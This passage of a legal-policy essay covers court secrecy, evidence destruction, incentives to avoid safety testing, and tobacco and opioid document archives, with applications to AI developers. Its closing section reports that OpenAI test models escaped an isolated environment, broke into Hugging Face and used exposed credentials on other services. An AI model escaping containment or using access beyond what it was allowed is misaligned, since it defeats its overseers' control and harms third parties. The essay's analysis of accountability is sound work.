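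In December 2006 James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who campaigned against forced psychiatric treatment, subpoenaed Egilman in an unrelated case. Egilman started sending him documents within days. Gottstein passed them to The New York Times and others, and the newspaper reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Engstrom and colleagues cite the leak as a case in which documents under a protective order clarified a drug's risks.

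In February 2007 Weinstein ruled that the subpoena had been a pretext for evading his protective order. He ordered Gottstein and several people who had received the documents to return them, but he did not order the Times to return its copies. He also refused to bar websites from posting the documents, because so many copies were already circulating that a ban would have achieved little.

### The case for secrecy

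If Weinstein had tolerated the leak, companies would have had less reason to trust protective orders and might have fought harder over every document. This is the best practical argument for the orders. Discovery also collects a lot of material that has little to do with the dispute, including trade secrets and facts about people outside the lawsuit. Rhinehart's donors had an interest in privacy, as do the ChatGPT users whose conversations OpenAI must produce. Arthur Miller, a law professor who opposed new limits on secrecy in 1991, argued that courts exist to resolve private disputes rather than to inform the public.

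These are good reasons to protect a formula or a patient's medical record, but much weaker reasons to hide a study of whether a product damages the liver. Companies also ask for more secrecy than they can defend. In one case the trial judge let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal they tried to protect only one page.

Some states have tried to protect legitimate secrets without letting companies hide dangers. In 1990 the Texas Supreme Court voted four to three to adopt Rule 76a, which presumes that settlements that probably affect public health or safety are open to the public, even if nobody filed them with a court. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, from the same year, voids any part of an agreement that conceals a public hazard or information that could help people protect themselves from one, but it still protects trade secrets unrelated to the hazard.

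Product lawsuits continued in Florida, but that is weak evidence that companies can tolerate openness, because a state senate committee found that the law was seldom invoked and rarely applied to private settlements. In 1992 a federal judge in Florida also refused to apply it to a protective order in a case against Ford. If other federal judges agree, such laws cannot open most of the documents that companies produce in federal MDLs. Congress has repeatedly considered a federal version but has never passed one.

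In 2002, South Carolina's federal judges banned the sealing of settlements filed with the court, but parties rarely file them.

### Do cases still settle?

Opponents of these laws predict that defendants will refuse to settle if they can't buy silence. The best test comes from California's STAND Act of 2018, which restricts secrecy in settlements of sexual assault, sexual harassment and sex discrimination claims. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 250,000 cases in Los Angeles, comparing how covered and uncovered cases changed after the law took effect.

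Stanford Law School (2026) sums up the law's effect on litigation as "not much". New filings of covered cases may have fallen slightly. At most, a modest share of cases took longer to resolve, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that the two sides fought harder. They could not measure settlement amounts directly, so they interviewed nearly two dozen lawyers, who said payments had held steady or risen.

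The study is good evidence that defendants will settle without complete secrecy, but weaker evidence about cases involving dangerous products. The STAND Act lets the parties hide the amount paid and the victim's identity, so a defendant can still keep some privacy. A harassment settlement may involve only one person's experience, while a company's memo about liver damage could support thousands of claims, so the manufacturer would lose far more from publicity and might prefer to risk a trial. The act also covers settlements rather than protective orders, so the study can't show whether companies would produce fewer documents without blanket secrecy.

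### Who would object?

In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a federal rule that would unseal documents 60 days after a case ended unless the court renewed the seal. The committee that drafts the rules doubted the problem was widespread enough to need a rule. In *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24*, Engstrom (2026) has since used the sealing study to ask the committee for a uniform national test.

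Even with a better test, judges would usually hear only from people who want secrecy. Outsiders intervene to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases where someone requests it, according to research by Elizabeth Rowe that Engstrom and colleagues cite. Engstrom and colleagues want courts to award attorneys' fees to outsiders who successfully challenge sealing. Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026) reports that their center at Stanford is also hiring a lawyer to bring such challenges.

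## Destroyed records, short retention and research never written down

A judge can unseal a document years later only if it still exists. Rolah McCabe, a 51-year-old from Melbourne who had smoked since she was 12, was dying of lung cancer when she sued British American Tobacco's (BAT's) Australian company in October 2001. According to the Center for Public Integrity, BAT gave her lawyers 844 documents, 788 of which were advertisements for the brands she smoked.

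### McCabe's missing documents

BAT once had far more documents to hand over. According to *Hired Guns and Smoking Guns* (Cameron, 2002), after another smoker, Phyllis Cremona, sued in 1996, BAT's lawyers found 30,000 documents that might be relevant and listed 11,600 of them for her, at a cost of about A$2 million. They also built a database that summarized most of the documents and rated how much damage each could do in court, from which the top rating, a five, meant a "knockout blow". Cremona's lawyers asked for only 200 documents. When her case ended in 1998, BAT demanded those back and destroyed thousands of the documents, along with the database.

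BAT said it was following its 1985 "Document Retention Policy". It had suspended the policy from November 1990 to March 1998 because at least one smoker was suing it in Australia throughout that time. The destruction began as soon as the last of these cases ended, according to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work.

In March 2002 the trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the policy was a way to destroy damaging papers under cover of "an apparently innocent house-keeping arrangement". BAT argued that in 1998 it had not expected more lawsuits, and that even if it had, it could lawfully destroy its own papers. Eames did not believe the first claim, partly because BAT had written to the legal aid authorities a few years earlier urging them not to fund lawsuits against tobacco companies. He decided that McCabe could no longer get a fair trial, struck out BAT's defense and left the jury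 to decide only the damages. The jury awarded her about A$700,000.

McCabe died that October, and in December an appeals court unanimously overturned the judgment. Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002) summarizes the court's reasons. The judges agreed that BAT had not complied with discovery, but thought a milder remedy, such as a further order to disclose, would have been enough. They also ruled that Eames should not have used BAT's confidential legal advice, on which he had based his finding about the policy's purpose. They held that a court could intervene over papers destroyed before a lawsuit only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice, and McCabe had alleged neither.

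The appeal did not change the undisputed fact that BAT had destroyed thousands of potentially relevant documents while it expected more lawsuits like McCabe's.

Frederick Gulson, the Australian company's secretary and lawyer in 1989 and 1990, later testified about its motive in the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco industry. "The whole purpose was to keep evidence out of the courts", he said of the policy. Gulson had left long before 1998, so he could not say why BAT destroyed the Cremona papers. But the judge, Gladys Kessler, believed him, and after reviewing many documents she found that BAT companies had destroyed papers and erased the database to keep evidence out of lawsuits. In 2006 an Australian judge in another case reached a similar conclusion on the evidence he had so far.

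That year the state of Victoria made it a specific crime to destroy evidence that a court is reasonably likely to need. If documents are missing, the state's judges can now presume disputed facts to be true or strike out a defense. McCabe's family and BAT settled confidentially in March 2011, according to the McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case*.

### When the software does the deleting

An email system that erases messages after 90 days destroys records without anyone having to decide to destroy them, as BAT's staff had to with the Cremona papers. Automatic deletion usually breaks no rule until the company has reason to expect a lawsuit, for example because an injured customer's lawyer has threatened one in writing.

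Rule 37(e) governs the penalties for losing electronic records. Federal courts used to apply very different standards, and some let a jury assume the worst after mere carelessness. The drafters of the current rule, in a note reprinted by e-Discovery Team, complained that companies were spending too much on preservation because they feared severe penalties. The new version took effect in December 2015 as a single national standard, according to Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*. It applies only if:

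- the company should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected
- the information disappeared because the company did not take reasonable steps to keep it
- nobody can restore it or replace it through more discovery

If the loss also hurts the other side, the judge can order only the measures needed to repair the damage. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors that they may or must assume it was unfavorable to the company, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against the company. Even gross negligence is not enough for these penalties, as the US District Court for the District of Maryland explains in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc.*

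Google's deletion of employee chats met this test. In 2020 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. Google's internal chat service deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours by default. Google told employees to keep relevant records but let each of them decide whether to turn chat history on. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the messages, since it could have kept those of everyone involved. He also found intent, partly because employees had switched the history off to discuss sensitive subjects. He told jurors that they could, but did not have to, assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google. The jury sided with Epic that December, though it is not known how much the instruction influenced the verdict.

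In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta declined to penalize Google for the same practice in the government's case over its search engine. He ruled against Google on the main question and saw no need for a penalty because it would not have changed the result, but he warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one".

AI developers now accuse each other of destroying evidence too. A company has to keep evidence when it plans to sue as well as when it expects to be sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that xAI directed employees to use self-deleting messages while xAI was planning to sue OpenAI.

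### OpenAI's deleted conversations

OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of users deleting them. The newspapers suing it over copyright feared that this was destroying evidence of how people used the chatbot to read their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations as of September 26, though it had to keep those it had already saved.

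The newspapers then argued that OpenAI had not preserved its logs properly. *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026) reported on that dispute in January 2026. In March, Wang put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law.

On July 9 the newspapers filed another motion, based on what OpenAI's witness Vinnie Monaco said when their lawyers questioned him a second time in April. They accused OpenAI of trying for two years to hide its ability to search its training data and logs for their work, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). A Russian news report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026), adds that OpenAI had allegedly already searched two samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, while developing a filter against copying.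 In March, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce two sets of logs of those sizes, so the newspapers presumably already knew the samples existed and learned from Monaco that OpenAI had searched them.

The newspapers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). They say the 20 million conversations OpenAI handed over are almost useless because its software made about 19 billion redactions in them, or roughly 950 per conversation. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, but names and addresses alone would hardly account for that many redactions, unless the newspapers counted every blacked-out word.

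OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people as their own case weakened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Outsiders can't check who is right because the newspapers' public filing has Monaco's key admissions blacked out, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the motion.

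The newspapers want money, a ban on some of OpenAI's evidence, and a finding that the deleted logs may have contained a great deal of their journalism. To get that finding, they would probably have to prove intent under Rule 37(e). The New York Times sued in December 2023, so OpenAI clearly had a duty to preserve evidence by 2025. OpenAI could answer that it deleted conversations because users had asked it to, and that the surviving samples, which total more than 100 million conversations, can replace what is gone. Rule 37(e) covers only lost data, so the accusation about search tools does not depend on it, and a judge can punish a company for misleading answers under other rules.

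### Keeping bad news out of writing

The Reynolds scientist who offered to remove research reports from the files, and the lawyers who cut figures from Meta's slides, were dealing with findings that someone had already written down. Companies also try to influence what employees write in the first place, which can mean there is no report to lose or delete. Google trained its staff to "communicate with care", and Mehta was taken aback by how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail".

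*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes similar advice from FindLaw, a legal information site, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw "may later implicate the company". If employees have to write something down, they can try to make it privileged. Gulson testified that BAT's policy included sending documents through a lawyer, marked as for legal advice, even if they would not otherwise have been privileged.

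A company can also decline to do the research, as Monsanto did when it dropped its skin absorption study. This is legally the safest choice, because the duty to preserve evidence does not require anyone to create it.

### Does a paper trail make companies careful?

Casper and colleagues think that companies can become safer because they fear their internal documents will be used against them in court. Suppose an engineer warns in an email that a product is dangerous. If the company ignores the warning and someone is hurt, the plaintiff can use the email to show that the company knew, and a jury may award punitive damages. That risk gives managers a financial reason to fix the product. Casper and colleagues call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or the 7D effect. An earlier version is known as the 6D effect.

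*Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California case, concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and the plaintiffs used those tests to win punitive damages. They would have had a weaker case if Ford had never run the tests.

The same fear can therefore lead a company to avoid doing the research. Suppose the paint-stripper company suspects that its product damages the liver. If it never runs a study, it expects to pay $10 million in claims, because few plaintiffs could prove what it knew. If it runs one, confirms the damage and changes nothing, it expects to pay $50 million. A safer formula would cost $30 million and prevent the claims, so the company would switch to it after confirming the damage. But if it cares only about money, it won't run the study, because it expects to pay only $10 million without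 one.

Courts can weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by holding a company responsible for what it should have found out. American product law often does this, but usually not for punitive damages. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that without a legal requirement to document risks, companies have a "perverse incentive" to suppress the evidence, so they expect the 7D effect to work well only where the law requires the records.

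### What breach investigators stopped writing

The best evidence on whether discovery discourages documentation comes from computer security. A hacked company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the hackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

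Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after courts refused in 2020 to treat reports on data breaches, including one on a breach at the bank Capital One, as privileged. One lawyer said about three-quarters of his cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. The timing makes it likely that fear of discovery caused the change, though the figures are one lawyer's estimate from memory.

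The missing reports also hurt the companies that had been hacked. Investigators said technical staff struggled to get money for better security without a written recommendation to show their managers. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when a company had defended itself well, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written down. Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether these companies had more breaches later, and some lawyers dismissed many of the recommendations as boilerplate.

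There is much less evidence that a written warning makes companies act. The FindLaw advice and the Ford case show why a company would fear its documents, but that fear could lead it either to fix a product or to stop writing emails. The earlier cases are mixed. An Instagram director said the slides that lawyers had edited led to new protections for teenagers, but DuPont's managers had the price of an incinerator in writing and didn't build it.

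### Would AI developers stop testing?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is "no reason to think AI will be immune" from what happened in cybersecurity. The comparison is only partly convincing. Cybersecurity investigators start work after a breach, when a lawsuit may be close, whereas AI developers run many of their evaluations before release and need the results to improve the model. The software that runs these tests also usually saves the model's answers and scores, so developers can't easily avoid leaving a record by discussing the results only by phone with a lawyer.

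Developers will therefore probably keep running the tests they need to build a product. They have less reason to run tests that can bring them only bad news, such as a study of whether people who talk to a chatbot every day for six months become more isolated. They could also save the scores of a safety test but tell staff not to write down their conclusions. A family's lawyers would then get only the scores, and would need their own expert to explain why those scores should have caused concern.

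Public promises affect this choice too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when developers acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they help plaintiffs argue that reasonable care includes meeting those standards. A developer that has promised to test for a danger can also hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. This gives developers that haven't made such promises a reason to keep quiet.

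Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping breach investigations confidential, whether or not a lawyer is involved, but requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. A similar rule for AI could let testers write frankly and still give injured people the results. Casper and colleagues instead propose requiring developers to assess the risks of their most advanced models and report what they find. In February 2025, they found that the European Union and South Korea already required internal risk assessments but the United States did not.

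A developer required to test could still choose an easy test. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a developer's documentation with its competitors' documentation. None of the seven governments they reviewed had done this.

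## Settlements that make companies publish their documents

A company that settles can agree to publish the documents it produced in discovery instead of paying to keep them secret. The cigarette makers agreed to this in Minnesota on May 8, 1998.

### The Minnesota terms

The Minnesota District Court's *Consent Judgment*, the order that put the settlement into effect, ended the protective orders on everything the companies had produced, except documents they still claimed were privileged or trade secrets. Anyone could read the released documents at the Minnesota depository. The companies also had to open their indexes and privilege logs, so readers could see that a withheld document existed. The companies would pay for the depository for ten years, after which the state archives would take the papers. BAT had to keep its depository in Guildford open for the same period.

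The judgment also required each company to send Minnesota copies of any new documents it produced in other American lawsuits about smoking and health. The copies were due within 30 days, but documents under a protective order were exempt. A company could therefore keep a new document out of the depository by agreeing on such an order with the next plaintiff, and judges almost always approve those agreements.

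Minnesota District Court's *Settlement Agreement and Stipulation for Entry of Consent Judgment* required the plaintiffs to return documents containing trade secrets, though they could keep a list of the document numbers. The companies would send the FDA a copy if it promised to protect the trade secrets. Papers that the companies had wrongly withheld as privileged did not automatically become public. The plaintiffs had 45 days to ask the court for permission to publish them, and the companies could still appeal over disputed documents. Only the parties could enforce the judgment, so a researcher could not sue under it over a missing document.

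### Two extensions

In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. It required them to put their documents on websites, with a searchable index, at their own expense. Its exemptions were broader than Minnesota's. A company could withhold anything it claimed was "confidential or proprietary business information", which could describe almost any internal memo.

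Judge Gladys Kessler extended these duties in 2006, when she ruled for the federal government in its racketeering case. The companies' appeals lasted almost four years. *Transparency as a remedy against racketeering*, by Muggli, Crystal and Klausner (2014), explains that the older duties were due to run out before the appeals ended, but the government and several health groups persuaded the companies to keep publishing until then.

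| | Minnesota judgment (1998) | Master Settlement Agreement (1998) | Kessler's order (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Two depositories | Company websites | Websites and the Minnesota depository |
| Deadline for new documents | 30 days | 45 days | From 2011, 45 days, or 90 if the company had to check for confidential information |
| End of the duty | 2008 | June 30, 2010 | September 1, 2021 |

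These duties bound only the companies that had signed an agreement or lost in court. Kessler ruled in 2011 that her order could not cover BAT. Japan Tobacco never signed the national agreement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* lists the resulting lack of transparency among the company's advantages over its competitors.

### Thirty-three million pages

The tobacco companies had themselves asked the court to open most of their documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* reports that Judge Fitzpatrick granted their request during the trial, in March 1998. The companies said they were keeping a promise their executives had made to Congress. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had called the request a public relations ploy, but he applauded the ruling.

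His suspicion was reasonable. The request did not cover trade secrets or documents the companies were still trying to withhold as privileged. Someone reading a page a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than 260 years to read the rest, and Walburn described many of the pages as "pure junk". A company that opens such a collection can say it has nothing to hide, even though the damaging pages are almost as hard to find as before.

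The first shortcut was the plaintiffs' own selection of documents. By 2002 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had put about 380,000 pages of it online. Users could search them by author, date, company or text, according to CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set*. But the software that turned the scanned pages into text made mistakes, such as reading "tobacco" as "toaco", and it had great trouble with handwritten notes in the margins. A text search could easily have missed one of the most damaging papers, a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris. He wrote that if important letters had to be sent, they should go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy".

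An index can also show what a company has failed to publish. In March 2011 the companies asked Kessler to let them close the Minnesota depository, which cost them $1 million a year. They argued that few people used it and that their websites would soon make it unnecessary. Staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which keeps its own archive of the documents, compared the depository's index with the websites' indexes and found more than 100,000 documents that were in the depository but not online. The companies then withdrew their request.

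Muggli and Klausner had both given statements for the side that wanted the depository kept open, and Klausner worked at UCSF. But the companies acknowledged the gap, so Muggli and Klausner's account of it is reliable. Their account does not show that anyone left the documents out deliberately.

The companies had also moved more than 3,000 documents from the depository's public shelves to a locked room, which the settlement allowed for documents they considered privileged or confidential. Kessler made them list these documents, and the government and the health groups could then challenge each removal. By 2014 more than 2,300 were public again. In a deal approved after the dispute over the depository, the companies agreed to pay $6.9 million to improve the UCSF archive, and in return they no longer had to index the people, organizations and brands mentioned in each document. UCSF took over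 the indexing, which was probably better for readers because the companies had no reason to make damaging papers easy to find.

### The archive and what researchers did with it

UCSF's collection began with the leaked Brown & Williamson papers. *The move to open* reports that Stanton Glantz, a UCSF professor of medicine, gave them to the university library in 1994, and that the university defended them in court when the tobacco industry sued.

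By September 2021 the tobacco collection held 92,553,761 pages in about 15 million documents. Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, counts 1,033 papers, news stories, government reports and books based on them, so the number of scientific papers is smaller. Glantz had helped to create the archive whose results he was counting. The whole library, which also covers drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies, held 15,194,052 documents at the end of that year (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2021).

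The documents helped change how companies may sell cigarettes. Kessler found, partly from internal papers, that the companies had deceived smokers about the health benefits of "low tar" brands. She banned such descriptions and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The government could demand documents itself, so it might have won without the depository, but Minnesota had already done much of the work of obtaining them. Researchers later used newer documents to show that companies had switched to pack colors to suggest the same health benefits.

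The World Health Organization (WHO) also used the documents. In 2000, a committee it had appointed drew largely on them to report that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine WHO's campaigns against smoking. In 2003, WHO's members adopted a tobacco treaty that requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

*Open Doorway to Truth* (Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues, 2009) ranks the release of the documents among the events that have done the most for tobacco control. That is hard to test, because taxes and smoking bans were also reducing smoking in those years. Hurt and his co-author Muggli also had a stake in the archive, since they had built much of their research on it.

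The archive is much less useful for studying recent decisions. In February 2014, the companies' listed documents included 328,000 from the previous ten years, but about 60 percent were unavailable because the companies claimed they were privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* used the archive to show how companies coordinated what they told a panel advising the FDA on supposedly safer tobacco products. But the companies withheld some papers, including drafts of their presentations, and the available documents could not prove that the companies had changed the panel's conclusions.

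### Opioids, Juul and Meta

In its 2015 settlement with Kentucky, Purdue got the state to destroy or return its copies of the company's documents. The bankruptcy plan that took effect in May 2026 instead requires Purdue and the Sacklers to publish more than 30 million documents, about twice as many as UCSF's whole library of industry documents held at the end of 2021. Purdue had much less to lose from publication by then, because it was shutting down and no longer needed doctors to trust it.

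UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened an archive for opioid documents in 2021. *How industry documents are made public matters* (Glantz, 2021) reports that several other opioid settlements include publication terms, as does North Carolina's settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul. Glantz argues that settlements should also specify the documents' format, how they are indexed and redacted, and who resolves disputes over individual documents. A poor index to 30 million documents could keep more of them from readers than a protective order covering a few thousand.

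NPR's list of terms in Meta's 2026 settlement doesn't include a document archive, though the full agreement may contain other terms. If Meta had no duty to publish its documents, outsiders would have to rely mainly on what lawyers filed in court or showed the jury.

### Who asks, and what it costs them

Governments negotiated most of these terms, and they have more reason than an individual to ask for them. Suppose a state sues the paint-stripper company, which expects a trial to cost it $50 million, plus $10 million in new claims once the toxicologist's memo comes out. The company would pay up to $60 million for a secret settlement but only $50 million for one that makes it publish the memo, so requiring publication could cost the state $10 million.

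The state may still benefit overall, because many of the people who would bring the new claims live there, and others would stop using the product before it damaged their livers. The house painter would be giving up his own money, and part of his lawyer's fee, to help strangers.

Governments don't always ask companies to publish their documents when they settle, as Kentucky's deal with Purdue shows. An attorney general can announce a large payment immediately, while the benefits of a document archive may take years to appear and go partly to people in other states.

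A plaintiff gives up less in a settlement to get documents published if the worst ones are already public. By the time Minnesota settled, Fitzpatrick had opened most of the pages at the companies' request, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had shown the jury some of the most damaging ones. The companies therefore probably did not demand much in return for keeping the depositories open. They had more reason to resist the duty to add documents from later lawsuits, because it was more useful to future plaintiffs.

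### Terms for an AI developer

Iowa is suing OpenAI partly over how the company tests its autonomous agents. If the state wanted publication terms in a settlement, it could ask for evaluation and red-teaming reports, the messages in which managers decided to release each model, and the company's incident investigations. The tobacco terms would be a good start, but they were not written for millions of private conversations or test results that could help someone build a weapon.

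The conversations should stay out of a public archive, because removing names would not hide every user's identity. The settlement could instead require OpenAI to publish statistics, such as how often its systems flagged talk of suicide and what staff did next. Approved researchers could study a sample of the conversations on a secure computer that prevents copying. A family could still publish a relative's conversations.

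A settlement would need a different rule for dangerous details. Suppose a company reports that its model gave usable instructions for making a toxin in 12 of 100 attempts. The public version of the report could include that score, the model version, the date, the company's own safety limit and its decision about release, but leave out the questions and answers. A government testing body could keep the complete report, much as Minnesota's judgment let the FDA have the tobacco companies' trade secrets. An attacker could use even the score to choose which model to try, so the settlement might let OpenAI delay publishing it until the company had fixed or retired the model.

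OpenAI would be tempted to label too many documents dangerous, just as the cigarette makers labeled too many confidential. An independent reviewer with technical training should therefore decide disputed redactions, and researchers and journalists should be able to request a review. OpenAI would have to publish an index of every report, including those it withheld, that gives the model version and the name of the test for each. It should also provide the scores as data files, because researchers can't easily compare thousands of scanned tables.

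Later lawsuits need a stronger clause than Minnesota's. Iowa can't cancel another court's protective order, but it could make OpenAI promise not to seek one for its safety evaluations, except for the parts that are private or dangerous. Deadlines like Kessler's would also suit products that change quickly. Her 2011 terms gave the companies 14 days after producing a document to list it online and 45 days to publish it.

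A duty to publish gives a developer another reason to avoid testing or writing down what it finds. The settlement would therefore have to name the tests that OpenAI must keep running and require it to put its conclusions in writing.

Iowa should also have a library copy all the documents at the start, at OpenAI's expense, rather than rely on the company's website. Tasker reports in *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF* that when Kessler's order expired in September 2021, the Minnesota depository had just closed to the public and the Philip Morris and Reynolds websites were due to come down. People could still read the documents online because UCSF had been copying them for more than twenty years.

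## When nobody has been hurt yet

The lawsuits that produced the tobacco and opioid archives began after people had fallen ill or died. But some of the dangers that AI developers test for, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, have not hurt anyone yet. If a developer's files show that such a danger is real, outsiders will struggle to obtain those files through discovery, because a lawsuit normally requires an injury.

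### Why a lawsuit needs an injury

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent false alerts about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 people could seek damages over the alerts, because the alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files. It compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

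The Court added that a risk of imminent and substantial harm can justify an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages.

State courts set their own standing rules, and some are more lenient. But someone who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused actual harm. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may be fined but doesn't owe damages.

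The plaintiff also has to allege plausible facts before seeing any of the company's files. The house painter could at least cite his liver damage, but someone worried about a model's hidden abilities would have to guess what the developer's tests had found.

### Who could get one test result?

Suppose a developer asks 40 people with no scientific training to plan how to make a weapon that could kill thousands. Half use its new model, and the other half use only a search engine. Experts judge that 11 of the 20 plans made with the model would probably work, compared with one of the 20 made with the search engine. The developer releases the model anyway and writes in its public safety report that the risk of such misuse is low. Nobody has used the model to hurt anyone, and nobody outside the company knows about the test.

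| Who acts | What they need | What they could get | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured user | An injury the model caused | Tests relevant to that injury | Only through a court filing or trial |
| People who want medical check-ups paid for | Exposure to something harmful, in a state that allows the claim | Research on that exposure | Only through a court filing or trial |
| State attorney general | A misleading statement to consumers | The tests and emails behind the statement | Often in part, in the complaint |
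| Investors | A misleading statement that mattered to the share price, and a loss | Tests, emails and testimony, once the judge lets the case proceed | Only through a court filing or trial |
| Shareholder asking for company records | Some evidence of possible wrongdoing | Mainly board minutes and presentations | Usually not |
| Competitor | Sales lost because of false advertising | Tests behind the advertising | Rarely |
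| Donor | An enforceable promise about how the company would use the gift | Records of whether it kept the promise | Only through a court filing or trial |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Reason to believe the company has relevant evidence | Almost any relevant record, and testimony | Usually only if the agency brings or settles a case |

An injured user is unlikely to get this result, since a weapons test has little bearing on, for example, a suicide.

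The residents in *Leach* could sue DuPont for check-ups before they fell ill, because C8 was already in their blood. The weapons test has not exposed anyone, and the danger depends on what a stranger decides to do. Courts are cautious about claims for check-ups even when the exposure is certain. In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to award a lump sum for check-ups to a railroad worker whose job had covered him in asbestos dust.

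A state has a better chance, because it can usually sue over a deceptive statement without finding a victim. Many attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. The developer would reply that "low" was an honest opinion, and that people who use a chatbot to write emails don't choose one based on weapons test results. The first argument is weak if the developer's own staff had told managers the opposite. The second is stronger, since these laws generally cover only statements that would matter to a customer.

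A 1995 federal law requires investors who sue to describe specific facts that strongly suggest intent to deceive. It also generally halts discovery until the judge has ruled on the company's motion to dismiss. Investors would therefore almost need to have the concealed test result before they could sue to get it. They also need a financial loss, and the share price probably won't fall until the truth comes out, so an investor suit is more likely to follow a leak than to reveal the result itself.

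A company about to sell shares to the public faces tougher rules, because buyers can sue over a false statement in its registration documents without proving intent. That gives the company a reason to mention bad news. Anthropic applied to go public on October 26, 2026, and Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the company warned that a federal investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

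Shareholders can also ask to inspect records without first suing for damages. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires them to show only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. A 2025 change in state law normally limits them to formal papers, such as minutes and material prepared for the board. If the safety team had presented the weapons result to the directors, a shareholder might get the slides.

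Board minutes can be useful evidence even if they never mention a danger. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder used the company's records to argue that its directors had no system for monitoring food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's highest court let the case proceed. But those deaths had already given the shareholder a reason to request the records. A company can also insist that its records stay confidential, and many shareholders in a private AI developer are funds and employees who would lose money if the findings became public.

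A competitor would have to show that it lost customers because they believed the safety report, and it would have to answer the same questions about its own tests. Usually only an attorney general, not a donor, can enforce a charity's promises, although Musk's suit did put OpenAI's safety reviews before a jury.

The FTC can demand records without a victim or a lawsuit. Federal law lets it treat a practice as unfair if the practice is "likely to cause substantial injury", so it can act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. It could probably get the weapons test more easily than anyone else in the table. But the law generally bars the agency from publishing records obtained this way unless the company consents or the agency uses them in a case.

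### What the public learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that the company later said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

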